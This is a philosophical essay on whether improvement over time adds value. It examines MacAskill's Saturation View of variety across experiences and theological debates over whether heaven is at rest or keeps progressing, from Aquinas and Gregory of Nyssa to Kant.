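Velleman has a better defence, because he values the relation between effort and success rather than the slope itself. He warns that if a means added its own value to the value of its end, we would have to pursue our goals as indirectly as possible. A student who fails an exam on purpose to triumph in the next one has not redeemed a misfortune. People do sometimes choose a harder start, as Nadia did when she walked up her father's mountain instead of letting a machine take her. But Nadia both made the effort of the climb and enjoyed the summit.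 If a society chose a century at 10 so that later centuries could improve on it, the people who suffered would all be dead before anyone benefited.

### Histories that nobody lives through

Velleman doubts that the order of good and bad times can matter to a cow. He assumes a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care about sequences, and he thinks nothing can be good in itself for a creature that can't care about it. A civilisation has no mind of its own, so on this view its rise can't be good for it either. Some of its members may read about that rise and be proud of it, but their pride is already part of their own welfare.

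In *The Shape of History*, Michal Masny considers whether a rising history might still be better without being better for anyone. He imagines people who live like mayflies, each generation dying before the next hatches. Storms and earthquakes become rarer over time in one version of their history and more common in the other. Masny thinks the two versions are equally good. He says the same of two histories in which only the taste of fruit and vegetables changes. These cases count against the view that improvement is good in itself, at least for histories. An improvementist could insist on a slight preference for the rising versions, but it would be hard to find much other reason to favor them.

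Velleman's account also changes when Masny extends it to history. A woman may redeem her own misfortune by learning from it, but learning from the discrimination our ancestors faced doesn't cancel their suffering. Velleman's couple can see their bad years as the foundation of their happiness because they lived through both.

Masny still thinks rising histories are usually better than falling ones, because a falling history usually involves people neglecting something valuable. In one of his examples, a society becomes more equal because it happens to discover resources that help its poorest members. In another, people start out equal but fail to maintain their equality. The second history seems worse even if the periods of equality are equally long. Like Cohen, Masny thinks we have a special reason to keep valuable things, and he adds that failing to keep them makes a history worse. On his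 account, we prefer rising histories because decline is bad, and improvement itself adds no value, so making early generations miserable would not in itself make a history better.

World S never declines, so it seems to do well on this account. But Masny also thinks that a history that stays at a middling level is usually worse than one that improves. He argues that people who look after medicine or the arts properly tend to improve them, so a long period without progress is a sign of neglect. This would not be true in World S, because welfare there can't go any higher. Masny could still object to its fixed arts, since he agrees with Scheffler that a culture has to change to survive. That would be a reason to want change rather than improvement, and it is doubtful that every culture needs to change. A village that has sung the same songs for three hundred years seems to be keeping a tradition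 alive if people teach the songs to their children and argue about how to sing them.

World S can also have improvement within individual lives, where the case for improvement is strongest. As in Broome's population where everybody rises from one level to another, young people in World S might live at 80 and an equal number of older people at 120. The society would then average 100 in every century, while every life in it got better. A carpenter there could spend years making bad chairs before she learnt to make good ones. She could expect her daughter's generation to live as well as her own, but not better.

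## Whether repeating the best experience adds value

The case for a stable optimum allows a perfect world to have no variety. If value simply adds up and one experience is better than every other, the best state is one in which everybody has that experience all the time.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that shares almost all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It spends the rest of time replaying a single, highly optimised experience throughout the part of the universe it can reach. Yudkowsky thinks leaving out this one value would be enough to make the future worthless.

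That is a harsh judgment of an experience stipulated to be as good as any could be. A trillion replays would seem to contain a trillion wonderful moments. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky might reply that an exact replay isn't a further experience at all, or that each replay is a further experience but adds less value than the one before.

### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains that match atom for atom and are in the same conscious state. He uses "Duplication" for the claim that there are two separate experiences and "Unification" for the claim that there is only one. He leaves aside whether there would be one person or two. If Unification is true, the mind Yudkowsky describes achieves nothing by repeating its favourite experience.

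Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is about pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no objection to it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed elsewhere. Bostrom finds this far-fetched. He also points out that the universe may well be infinite, in which case random physical processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would exist whatever we did.

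Unification would also undermine our trust in measurements. Astronomers have found that the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will be misled into reading 3.1 instead, but they are so rare that we can assume we aren't among them. If Unification is true, each precise experience exists exactly once. Experiences of reading 3.1 would then presumably be as common as experiences of reading 2.7, so our own reading would be no evidence of the true temperature.

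These arguments show that Unification has unwelcome consequences, but a determined believer could accept them. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, the only defender of Unification Bostrom found, argued for it as part of his case that all conscious life belongs to a single person. But most of us would refuse to copy a brain in agony, and the refusal makes little sense unless the copy would add to the suffering.

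Bostrom adds that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. Suppose a computer is running a conscious mind, and someone splits each of its wires and components in two with a sheet of insulation. There are now two computers running identical minds. If the insulation leaks, Bostrom thinks there could be more than one experience but fewer than two. Only the quantity of the experience would change, while its nature would stay the same.

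### Why adding up welfare favours copies

If Duplication is right, Yudkowsky's mind produces a new experience with every replay. On the total view, which ranks worlds by the sum of their welfare, each replay then adds as much value as the first. MacAskill argues against this conclusion in *The Saturation View*, an April 2026 draft for Forethought.

He compares two worlds with the same enormous population. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill finds Variety better, but two widely accepted principles together imply the opposite:

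- *Pareto:* if two worlds contain the same individuals, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better.
- *Anonymity:* if two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains only a monk at 98, a cellist at 99 and a mathematician at 100. If we raise the monk and the cellist to 100 without otherwise changing their lives, Pareto implies that the world is better. Anonymity implies that this improved world is exactly as good as a world of three identical mathematicians at 100, since both have three people at 100. The world of three mathematicians is therefore better than Variety.

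Anyone who prefers Variety has to give up at least one of the two principles. Anonymity is the obvious one to give up, because it treats everything about people except their welfare as irrelevant. MacAskill restricts both principles to cases where the two worlds also contain the same kinds of lives or experiences, so his versions can't rank three mathematicians against a more varied trio.

People have never faced a clear choice between variety and welfare, because governments that enforced uniformity usually made their subjects worse off. MacAskill thinks digital minds could make this choice real. Designers could search for the mind that yields the most welfare per unit of resources, then run as many identical copies as possible. He says that on nearly every existing theory of how to rank populations, the best possible future would then be a monoculture, a world filled with copies of one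 life or experience.

### How the Saturation View counts similar experiences

MacAskill's alternative starts by sorting experiences into types. A type describes what an experience is like, for example whether it is joyful or awed, visual or auditory, simple or complex, but not how much welfare it contains. Together, the types form a landscape of possible experiences, in which similar types lie close together, as similar shades do on a colour wheel.

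Each good experience adds intensity to its own place in the landscape and some to the places nearby. A saturation function then converts the intensity at each place into value. The function is concave, which means that each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and it has an upper limit that it never reaches. Bad experiences go through the same steps separately, and their total is subtracted at the end. In symbols, the value of a world is

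V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s),

where I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience at place s, φ is the saturation function, which rises from 0 towards 1, and C(s) is the most value that place s can hold. The measure μ gives the size of each region.

MacAskill illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The central cell is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, and each of the other eight is for one type of stronger experience. A strong experience spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. A cell with intensity x has value x/(x + 1), so its value is always less than 1.

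Put 12 units of welfare into a single type in the middle of the top row. That type reaches six cells, so each gets 2 units and is worth 2/3, for a total of 4. Now give half of the 12 units to the type in the middle of the bottom row. The top and bottom rows get 1 unit per cell, while the middle row, which both types reach, gets 2. Six cells are worth 1/2 and three are worth 2/3, for a total of 5. Larger amounts of welfare widen the gap:

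| Total welfare | All in one type | Split between opposite types |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 24 | 4.80 | 6.40 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.73 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |

Any number of copies of one type is worth less than 6 in total, and less than 4 if the type is in a corner. The value of a varied world can get arbitrarily close to 9. In this model, 24 units of welfare split between two opposite types are therefore better than any amount in one type.

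The toy model exaggerates how fast copies lose their value. In the full theory, MacAskill wants each experience to reach only a tiny part of the landscape, so that filling most of it would take trillions of trillions of different types. He also wants the saturation function to stay almost straight until there are a great many near-copies. One function he suggests is x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k). When k is 10, halfway to its limit, this function differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000.

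MacAskill says in his replies to critics that a second copy of a blissful life would add almost as much value as the first. If the total view were combined with Unification, an exact copy would add nothing, but a copy with a slightly different shade of wallpaper would count in full. The best future might then contain an immense number of lives that differed only in such details, which isn't the kind of variety MacAskill had in mind. On his view, the change of wallpaper makes almost no difference, because the two lives are in nearly the same place in the landscape.

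### First loves and copies of David

MacAskill gives four arguments for valuing variety for its own sake. In one, he asks readers to imagine a wonderful moment, such as falling in love or having a flash of insight, that is far better than anything anyone has felt so far. This moment never happens, because another is very slightly better and the world consists of endless repetitions of that one. MacAskill feels this as a tremendous loss. His reaction resembles the old theological idea that a perfectly good creator would make many kinds of worthwhile creature instead of only the best kind.

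He also asks whether someone who could live for an extraordinarily long time would choose to relive their best experience repeatedly or to have many different excellent ones. He thinks most people would choose variety, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored of the repetition. If variety is good within a life, it may also be good across lives. Some utilitarians already compare worlds by asking which would be better for someone who had to live everyone's life in turn.

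This is probably his most persuasive argument, but our preferences about our own lives may depend on memory. Someone who spends a year in Venice after a year in the Alps can compare them and tell her friends about both. Nobody in Variety lives through everyone else's life. The cases would be more alike if you forgot each experience before the next began. Even then, the chemist who keeps rediscovering one molecule seems to have a worse career than the one who finds ten, but the difference is less obvious for pleasures such as eating a peach.

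MacAskill's third argument is about things that seem to matter most the first time. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica, and the replicas are worth less the more of them there are. Reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. If repeated statues and expeditions are worth less, repeated experiences might be too.

These examples combine the idea that repetition adds less value with the separate idea that the first instance is special. We may value the original *David* because Michelangelo carved it, which isn't true of the replicas. But the Saturation View treats exact copies of an experience alike. It assigns a total value to a thousand copies, and calling one of them "first" only marks where we start counting. If a thousand explorers had all reached the Pole at the same instant, the total would be just as high as if they had arrived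 one after another. People who especially admire Roald Amundsen for getting there first are valuing his place in history, which the Saturation View doesn't count.

The fourth argument is that valuing variety helps with other problems in population ethics. The best known is the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent lives. In the toy model, barely good experiences reach only the central cell, so even infinitely many of them can't be worth more than 1. The limit on total value also means that a tiny chance of an even larger paradise never outweighs the certainty of an excellent world.

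MacAskill gets these results partly by stipulating that barely good experiences can fill only a small part of the landscape, and he admits that one reason for the stipulation is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. His other, independent reason is that a moment of creative insight can't be barely pleasant in the way a bike ride can. This is plausible for single experiences but less so for whole lives, because a life can contain every kind of joy and enough misery to cancel nearly all of it.

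### Whom variety benefits

Some people, including the philosopher Elliott Thornley, don't share the intuition that Variety is better. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better, because moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes someone's life worse and nobody's better. We could tell that person that the universe is now more varied, but no one benefits from that. He quotes Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

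MacAskill replies that he never claimed Variety was better for each person. He values a pattern across the whole world, as people do when they think that art, knowledge or wilderness matters apart from anyone's welfare. He adds that someone could make a similar complaint about a day in a varied life, objecting that the Tuesday on which you hear a good concert might have been your best day ever. We wouldn't take the complaint seriously, because that Tuesday is part of a richer life.

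The comparison works only if a world is a single whole, as a life is. Days have no interests of their own, and the person who gives up a perfect Tuesday also gets Wednesday, whereas the monk in our example gives up 2 units and gets nothing in return. MacAskill suggests that the boundaries between people may not matter much from an impartial point of view, and that perhaps "we are all living one life", but a critic of variety is unlikely to accept this.

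But Thornley's objection is strongest if the same people exist in both worlds. If the monk would never have existed in Homogeneity, choosing Variety hasn't made him worse off, and he has an excellent life. The choice then harms no one, although the world still contains less welfare than it could have.

Other critics explain the intuition away by saying that we imagine a uniform world as boring, or as one where nobody learns anything, which is close to the Cosmos Institute's view that variety matters for discovery. Another commenter on Forethought's newsletter points out that the best-off person in Variety presumably has friends, and those friends don't exist in Homogeneity. The copies would either be deluded about their relationships or spend their lives among people exactly like themselves. We might therefore prefer Variety because lives in Homogeneity would be worse than described.

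We can test this explanation by copying something larger. A reader of MacAskill's replies suggests an improved version of the Earth, with all its friendships and disagreements, repeated over and over. Suppose there are a million such planets, too far apart for anyone ever to learn about the others. Nobody is deceived or short of company. The reader doesn't find these planets obviously worse than a million different ones, and the preference for difference seems much weaker here than it was for identical people. For many of us, though, some of it remains. A million copies of the *Iliad* on a million planets still seem less of an achievement than a million different epics.

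### Lives that should not matter

The Saturation View gives up separability, and philosophers often illustrate the difficulty with ancient Egypt. The happiness of the pharaohs seems irrelevant when people decide whether to have a child today. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) raises this kind of objection to a different theory, on which the value of a population is the sum of each generation's average welfare, because unrelated lives could still affect the value of adding a new one. Tarsney now has to answer a similar objection to his own theory, the Saturation View.

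MacAskill thinks any theory that values variety must violate separability, since a world is varied only if its parts differ from one another. He argues that separability fails in fewer cases on his theory than on its rivals. If two populations share no part of the landscape, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. Egyptians or distant aliens affect the value of our experiences only if theirs were much like ours and there were enormous numbers of them. If history already contained trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society, MacAskill thinks it would be quite natural to prefer creating something new.

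That reply handles ordinary cases, such as the commenter who asks whether having an identical twin makes him count for less. It works less well against another commenter's example of the first M&M ever tasted. Suppose one cell in the toy model is empty and another has an intensity of 1,000. Adding a tiny new pleasure of 0.009 units to the empty cell is worth about 0.0089, while adding another 1,000 units to the other cell is worth only about 0.0005. In the model, then, it would be better to let one person taste the first M&M in history than to give a vast number of people a familiar kind of bliss.

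MacAskill could reduce the value available in the M&M's part of the landscape, or make the saturation function level off much later. Either change would make cases like the example rarer, but neither would rule them out, because the value of a further blissful life still approaches zero as the number of copies grows. Someone who thinks each person's happiness matters for that person's sake will find this hard to accept, however many copies there are.

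Sorting whole lives into types raises a similar difficulty about whom to help, because it implies that we should sometimes help a person with an unusual life before a worse-off person with an ordinary one. Partly for this reason, MacAskill prefers to sort experiences. A person with an unusual life still has experiences, such as headaches, that are much the same as everyone else's.

### Varied tortures and infinite worlds

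Variety is less appealing when the experiences are bad. In MacAskill's Diverse Hell, a vast number of people each suffer a different torture. In Uniform Hell, the same number of people suffer exact copies of the worst one. MacAskill leans towards thinking Diverse Hell is worse, but his intuition is weak. Many of us will think Uniform Hell is worse, since everyone there suffers at least as much. He replies that the Saturation View could treat all bad experiences as a single type, and then diversity wouldn't make hell any worse.

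That would settle the comparison between the hells but strengthen the objection to his theory that MacAskill considers most serious, which he calls the "cheap suffering" problem. If the value of suffering also approaches a limit, then in a world that already contains enough of it, further suffering of a similar kind makes almost no difference. If all suffering were of one type, every new agony would be similar to earlier ones, so the world would reach that point sooner unless the limit were much lower. Bostrom rejected Unification because it implies that copying a brain in agony does no moral harm. On this version of the Saturation View, the first copies would make the world worse, but after enough of them, another would make almost no difference.

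MacAskill could avoid the problem by adding up suffering without limit. He resists this because a tiny chance of an immense number of slightly bad lives could then outweigh a near certainty of paradise. He also argues that any theory with a limit on badness has a version of the original problem once we account for uncertainty. If he is right, every option is unattractive. But his opponent can reply that a tortured person's pain matters just as much however many others are in pain, and this claim seems more certain than any of MacAskill's reasons for wanting a limit.

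An infinite universe is also a problem for MacAskill's theory. If chance produces every kind of experience infinitely often, every part of the landscape is already full, and it seems nobody can make the world better or worse. The theory does handle one infinite case better than the ordinary total view. If a world contained only infinitely many copies of one happy life, adding a few very different happy lives would improve it on MacAskill's theory, whereas the ordinary total would stay infinite. But MacAskill concedes that our own universe may already be full.

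He leans towards solving this with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Each region would then fall short of its limit by an infinitely small amount, and another good experience could make an infinitely small improvement. That would let people rank their options again, but it seems to remove their reason to prefer variety. Let N be an infinite intensity that every region already has. Adding a units of intensity to any region increases its value by

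(N + a)/(N + a + 1) − N/(N + 1) = a/((N + 1)(N + a + 1)).

For any finite a, this is almost exactly proportional to a and is the same whichever region receives the new experience. People choosing between a local Variety and a local Homogeneity should therefore pick the one with more welfare, as the total view also recommends. Variety would still matter if some kinds of experience were much rarer than others across the universe, but nobody could find out which kinds were rarer.

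### Variety without change

If MacAskill can answer these objections, premise 2 of the case for a stable optimum, that each moment's value depends on that moment alone, would be false, which would be a problem for World S. Suppose its people have 6 units of welfare a century, all of one type from the middle of the top row. Their first century is worth 3 and their tenth adds only about 0.05, even though they enjoy it just as much. They could do far better by switching to the opposite type halfway through.

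MacAskill doesn't ask whether his theory favours change, but the toy model suggests an answer. It counts how many experiences of each type there are, and their dates make no difference. The same people could have had both types side by side from the beginning, with 3 units of each in every century:

| History | Value after five centuries | Value after ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| One type throughout | 5.00 | 5.45 |
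| One type, then the opposite type | 5.00 | 7.73 |
| Both types side by side throughout | 6.79 | 7.73 |

The world that changes halfway ends with the same total value as the world that never changes. But it has less value after five centuries, so the unchanging world is the safer choice if a disaster might end both early. A world that contained every type at once and kept them all for ever would also score as well as one that realised them in turn, provided each type got the same amount of welfare. The value of variety therefore doesn't by itself favour change.

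Some types may exist only in a changing world. MacAskill allows a type to include how an experience rises or falls over time, but a single evening in World S can have that shape. The memory clinic could also help people there feel the thrill of being first. If the theory sorted achievements instead of experiences, actually being the first to do something could be its own type, and World S would run out of such firsts after its first century.

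It may also be impossible for every type to exist at once. Berlin thought the society that produced the *Iliad* could not also have produced the plays of Racine, and a small population has room for only so many ways of life. MacAskill warns that even a joyful and diverse future might realise only a small part of the possible value if all its lives were of human origin and it left out stranger kinds of mind. If the types couldn't all exist together, people would have a good reason to alternate between them. But once every type had had an equal turn, people could repeat the same sequence for ever without losing anything.

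## Whether heaven is at rest or keeps progressing

Some theologians have expected even less change in heaven than in a varied sequence of activities repeated forever. Others have expected the blessed, as they call the people there, to grow happier without end. The same dilemma has recurred throughout this dispute, which is more than sixteen centuries old. If the blessed are still progressing, they seem to lack something and so aren't yet perfectly happy, but if they lack nothing, they seem to have nothing left to do.

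### Aquinas on rest

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, held that heaven is at rest. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that perfect happiness consists in seeing what God is, which theologians call the beatific vision. Someone who sees an eclipse keeps wondering what causes it until she finds out. Similarly, someone who knows that the world has a first cause, but not what that cause is, will want to know more. She can rest only when she sees the first cause itself, because there is no earlier cause to ask about.

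Rest in this sense still involves activity. Aquinas follows Aristotle in treating happiness as an activity that is complete at every moment, and he thinks the blessed will see God in a single act that never stops.

In an article of the same work, *Whether happiness once had can be lost?*, Aquinas argues that those who see God cannot lose their happiness. He is answering the objections that human beings are changeable, so they might hold their happiness in a changeable way, and that a will that can choose opposites might choose to stop. Aquinas replies that people give up a good only if they find some fault in it or think it keeps them from something better, and those who see God find no fault in him and know that nothing is better. God would take the vision away only as a punishment, but people who see him clearly never do anything to deserve one. No created thing is powerful enough to drag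 them away from him.

Aquinas also thinks that happiness must be permanent to be perfect. If the vision were to end, the blessed would either know this and be sad, or not know it and be mistaken about the thing they love most. This is a demanding standard, since people enjoy holidays they know will end. Aquinas could agree that such a holiday is good but deny that it is perfect. By the same standard, the people of World S would not be perfectly happy if they expected to die at eighty.

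Aquinas also argues that heaven would not become boring. Nothing grows tedious while we look at it with wonder, and no created mind ever fully grasps God, so the wonder never stops. This explains why God stays interesting, but Aristotle thought pleasure fades because the mind tires. To explain why the minds of the blessed don't tire, Aquinas needs his belief that God strengthens them beyond their natural powers.

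Aquinas thinks people in heaven don't go on learning about God, even if they never fully grasp him. In *The Attainment of Beatitude*, the part of the *Summa* about how people reach happiness, he says one person can be happier than another because everyone in heaven sees the same God, but some are better prepared to enjoy him. How well each person sees God depends on how much she loved him in this life, and it stays the same afterwards.

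Aquinas did allow one later gain. He believed that souls can see God before the resurrection gives them back their bodies. *Keeping the Vision* explains that a papal ruling of the 1330s left open whether their happiness becomes more intense at the resurrection. Aquinas had held in an early commentary that it does, but in the *Summa* he says that it increases only in extent. Before then, the soul has everything it wants, but not in every way it would like, because its body doesn't yet share in the happiness. This concession is awkward, because if a soul can be perfectly happy while it waits for its body, it is hard to see why it couldn't be perfectly happy while it waited to see more of God.

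### The last movement in paradise

Abu al-Hudhayl, who taught in Basra around 800, reportedly expected a more literal rest. He was an early leader of the Muʿtazilites, a school of Islamic theology known for its rational arguments. None of his writings survives, so R. M. Frank's *Abū al-Hudhayl al-ʿAllāf* (1987) relies on fragmentary reports by later writers. According to those writers, he taught that even the activity of the blessed would one day end in a state of bliss that could never change.

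According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Abu’l-Hoḏayl al-ʿAllāf*, Abu al-Hudhayl held that the things God can do are finite in number. This gave him an argument against people who thought the world had always existed, because if the total of possible things has an end, it should also have had a beginning. But it also meant that paradise would run out of movements, so his reasoning didn't depend on what makes people happy. Williams thought a person of fixed character would run out of interesting things to do, and Abu al-Hudhayl drew a similar conclusion about the whole of creation.

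His physics at least made a motionless paradise conceivable. He thought some properties, such as life and colour, can last from one moment to the next, while a movement exists only for an instant. A person could therefore stay alive, and presumably happy, after their last movement.

Most of his contemporaries were shocked, because they thought the pleasures of paradise involved movement. Someone reaching for a cup when the last movement ended would never drink from it. Encyclopaedia Iranica names three critics from his own school, Abu Musa al-Murdar, Jaʿfar ibn Harb and Hisham al-Fuwati. Islamic Content's *al-Hudhayliyyah*, a hostile summary of his teaching, also repeats the charge that God could then do nothing more. According to Muʿtazilite tradition, Abu al-Hudhayl eventually gave up the idea, though some of his pupils seem to have kept it.

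In *The Incoherence of the Philosophers*, written in the 1090s, the theologian al-Ghazali gave a more general reply to the argument that an endless future is as impossible as an endless past. He argued that all of the past has already happened, but there will never be a time when all of the future has happened. If the blessed take one walk a day for ever, the number of walks they have taken will be finite on any given day. Someone can therefore believe both that the world had a beginning and that paradise will never end. This doesn't show that God can always do one more thing, but few people who believe he is omnipotent would doubt that he can.

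### Gregory of Nyssa and the infinite climb

Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, thought people could approach God for ever without arriving. Scholars call his doctrine epektasis, from the Greek word St Paul uses for straining towards what lies ahead.

Gregory of Nyssa claims in *Life of Moses* that a good thing can be limited only by its opposite, as life is limited by death. According to *Imagine That* (2016), he then reasons that nothing outside God limits God, so if God's goodness had a limit, its opposite would have to be part of God's nature. Gregory thinks that is impossible and concludes that God's goodness is unlimited. Anyone who wants to share in it therefore wants something that has no end.

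The opening claim is doubtful, because a thing could contain a limited amount of good and nothing bad. A sonata that lasts twenty minutes has finite beauty, even if nothing ugly follows it. But this matters little to the dispute over heaven, because Aquinas also believed that God is infinite.

Gregory finds his doctrine in the Book of Exodus. Moses has already spoken with God many times, but he still asks to see God's glory. God tells him that nobody can see his face and live, puts him in a cleft in the rock, and lets him see only his back. Gregory points out that a follower sees the back of the person he is following, and takes the story to mean that seeing God means following him. In *Moses and the Vision of God*, a translation of this passage, God grants what Moses desires by leaving the desire forever unfulfilled, and each thing Moses is shown makes him able to want more. Anyone who thought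 he had grasped God completely would have mistaken his own ideas for God.

Gregory thought endless progress kept the blessed safe. The earlier theologian Origen had suggested that minds once contemplated God, had their fill of him and fell away. Gregory thought this couldn't happen, because nobody can have their fill of an infinite good. He also compared bad lives to climbing a sand dune, where people slide back however hard they work. The blessed can keep advancing in the good because their love of it never wavers, just as a man can climb on rock because his footing is firm.

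Gregory warns that a person who stops in the race of virtue begins the race of evil. He believes that created beings are always changing and so must be getting either better or worse. But some changes make a person neither better nor worse, and a woman who has been honest for thirty years can stop becoming more honest without starting to lie. His case for endless progress doesn't depend on this warning. If God is infinite and people can always come nearer to him, there is no best attainable state, and premise 1 of the case for a stable optimum is false.

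### Leibniz and Edwards

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz reached a similar view in *Principles of Nature and Grace* (1714). In section 18, he writes that the highest happiness can never be complete, because God is infinite and nobody can know him entirely. He adds that it shouldn't be complete either, because full enjoyment with nothing left to desire would make our minds dull. He says we should hope instead for "a perpetual progress to new pleasures and new perfections".

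The second of these claims is about human minds and could be true even if God were finite. It is also the one Aquinas would reject, because he thinks the blessed can go on wondering at God after they have stopped looking for anything else. Leibniz doesn't argue for it in this passage. Experience partly supports it, since people with nothing to look forward to often become dull, but those people were not seeing God as the blessed do.

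Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century New England minister, described endless progress more exactly. In *The End for Which God Created the World*, published after his death, he compares the saints' growing union with God to something rising at a steady speed towards an infinite height. Suppose a saint starts at 100 and rises by one unit a century. After a thousand centuries she is at 1,100, and the remaining distance is still infinite. In Kolakowski's asymptotic growth, by contrast, the steps must get smaller.

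No saint reaches perfect union with God at any particular time. Edwards thinks God can still aim at this union, because God sees the whole endless ascent at once. That gives the whole history a value that no single moment in it has, contrary to premise 2.

Edwards also argued in his private notebooks that the saints must grow happier because they keep receiving new ideas. If they forget none of the old ones, their knowledge of God increases, and their love and joy increase with it. The argument depends on their memory growing without limit.

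### Kant's objections to both pictures

Immanuel Kant defended endless progress in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), arguing that we need immortality because the approach to perfect virtue never ends. Six years later, in *The End of All Things*, he found fault with both endless progress and eternal rest.

He writes that if all change stops, thinking must stop too, because we think by passing from one thought to another in time. For beings like us, a life without change looks the same as annihilation. He notes that people imagine the inhabitants of heaven singing the same hallelujah for ever, and those of hell wailing the same lament.

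This is a serious difficulty for Abu al-Hudhayl. Aquinas can reply that the blessed don't pass from thought to thought, because they see everything that matters at once. Kant would doubt that a human mind could do this. Aquinas would agree that it couldn't without God's help, so the two disagree mostly about whether such help is intelligible.

Kant objected that nobody could be content with endless progress. Each state is worse than the next, so an endless ascent is also an endless series of evils, even if greater goods outweigh them. He thought that people who brooded on this ended up longing for nothingness, and he blamed such brooding for some mystics' wish to be swallowed up in God.

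But a state isn't an evil just because a better one follows it. A child of seven who loves her picture books isn't badly off just because she will one day love novels. Kant is right that things could always be better for a saint on Edwards's ascent. Thinking about the year when she will reach 1,100 might make her impatient, but it might equally make her glad.

He advised us to live as if our condition will always go on improving, while our commitment to the good stays fixed. This resembles Gregory's climber, who can move because the rock stays still.

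### Lacking nothing and having something to do

Those who believe heaven keeps progressing can answer the dilemma by distinguishing not having something from not having something one ought to have. Aquinas uses a distinction like this when he discusses evil. A stone can't see, but it isn't blind, because only an animal that ought to see can be blind. In *On the Soul and the Resurrection*, Gregory compares the soul to a jar that grows as it fills. Suppose a saint can take in 100 units of joy and has 100. A century later she can take in 101 and has 101. The extra unit is a real gain, but she never had less joy than she could hold.

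The jar doesn't quite fit Gregory's account of Moses, though, because it is always full and Moses always wants more than he has. A saint who wants more than she has does lack something, at least in her own eyes. Gregory could say that such a desire doesn't hurt. Someone who has finished the first volume of a wonderful novel and has the second on the table wants to read it and is not unhappy. Desire makes people miserable when they doubt they will get what they want, and the saint is sure she will.

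Another question is why God doesn't make the jar larger to begin with. If every finite jar could be larger, God has to start somewhere, and one could make the same complaint about any starting size. That explains why the saint doesn't start at the top, but not why she should start at 100 rather than a million.

Defenders of rest deny that people must lack something in order to have something to do. Two old friends talking in a garden are doing something, although they aren't trying to achieve anything. Aquinas even allows the blessed a kind of hunger, quoting a verse from Ecclesiasticus in which Wisdom promises that those who eat her will hunger still. He means only that people never feel they have had too much of spiritual goods.

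Both sides give the blessed a desire that doesn't hurt and an activity that doesn't tire them, but they disagree about whether the blessed will see God more clearly over time. The believer in progress seems to have the stronger argument, if we grant that God is infinite and that people could see him more clearly. A soul whose vision never improves may be content, but it would be better off seeing more, and Aquinas admits that other souls do. He has to reply that the soul's time for growing is over, which is a doctrine about when God judges people and doesn't follow from the nature of happiness.

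Aquinas also says that a single soul enjoying God would be perfectly happy with no neighbour to love, although he expects the blessed to have friends and thinks friendship makes their happiness more fitting. Many people would find a heaven with friends much better than one without. If they are right, the vision of God alone leaves out something that matters, and resting in it can't be the whole of a perfect life.

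### Freedom without the possibility of going wrong

Recent philosophers of religion have worried more about freedom. If people in heaven can never turn away from God, they may seem to no longer choose to love him. In *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, Timothy Pawl and Kevin Timpe (2009) try to show that people in heaven can be free even though they can't sin. Like many theists, Pawl and Timpe assume that people don't act freely if causes outside their control determine everything they do.

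They answer that the blessed made themselves unable to sin. Over a lifetime of free choices, a woman can form a character that gives her no reason to do certain things. She couldn't bring herself to sell her daughter at any price, for example, and we don't consider her less free, because she formed that character herself. The blessed have such a character with respect to every sin, but they can still choose freely among good things, such as whether to sing or visit a friend.

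Steven Cowan (2011) replies that if people can be free without being able to sin, God might have made everyone like that from the start and avoided a great deal of evil. On Pawl and Timpe's account, a character given to people by God would not be their own. This seems a fair answer for adults, but a baby who dies has formed no character, so the account needs some period after death in which she can make the choices she missed. She would have no such period if she went straight to a heaven that never changed.

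In a later essay, *Paradise and Growing in Virtue* (2017), Pawl and Timpe argue that people who can no longer sin might still become more virtuous. If anyone whose honesty is above 90 out of 100 never lies, a saint can grow from 91 to 99 without ever having been dishonest in heaven, so progress needn't imply a fault. It is less clear how the blessed could grow in some virtues, since nobody can practise courage where there is no danger, or help the poor where nobody is poor. Growth in gratitude and love is more plausible, because the blessed would keep finding occasions for them.

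Eric Silverman, in *Conceiving Heaven as a Dynamic Rather than Static Existence* (2017), uses the same kind of picture against boredom. He thinks critics who follow Williams tend to assume a heaven where nothing happens, whereas people who kept learning and deepening their friendships would not need to repeat themselves. This gives people enough to do, but it doesn't help Kagan's mathematician, who had stopped caring. Gregory can reply that love of God grows each time God satisfies it, which Silverman's picture doesn't establish by itself. But EM's love of music faded as it was satisfied, and Gregory's only basis for saying that God differs from opera in this respect is that he already believes it.

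### What needs an infinite God

Much of what Aquinas says about permanence could be true of a finite good. If people had the best thing they could ever have, saw it clearly and knew they would keep it, they would have no reason to give it up or fear losing it. Neither the distinction between lacking and missing nor the idea that some activities are complete in themselves depends on God. Pawl and Timpe's account of character would apply to any community whose members had become good enough never to consider murder.

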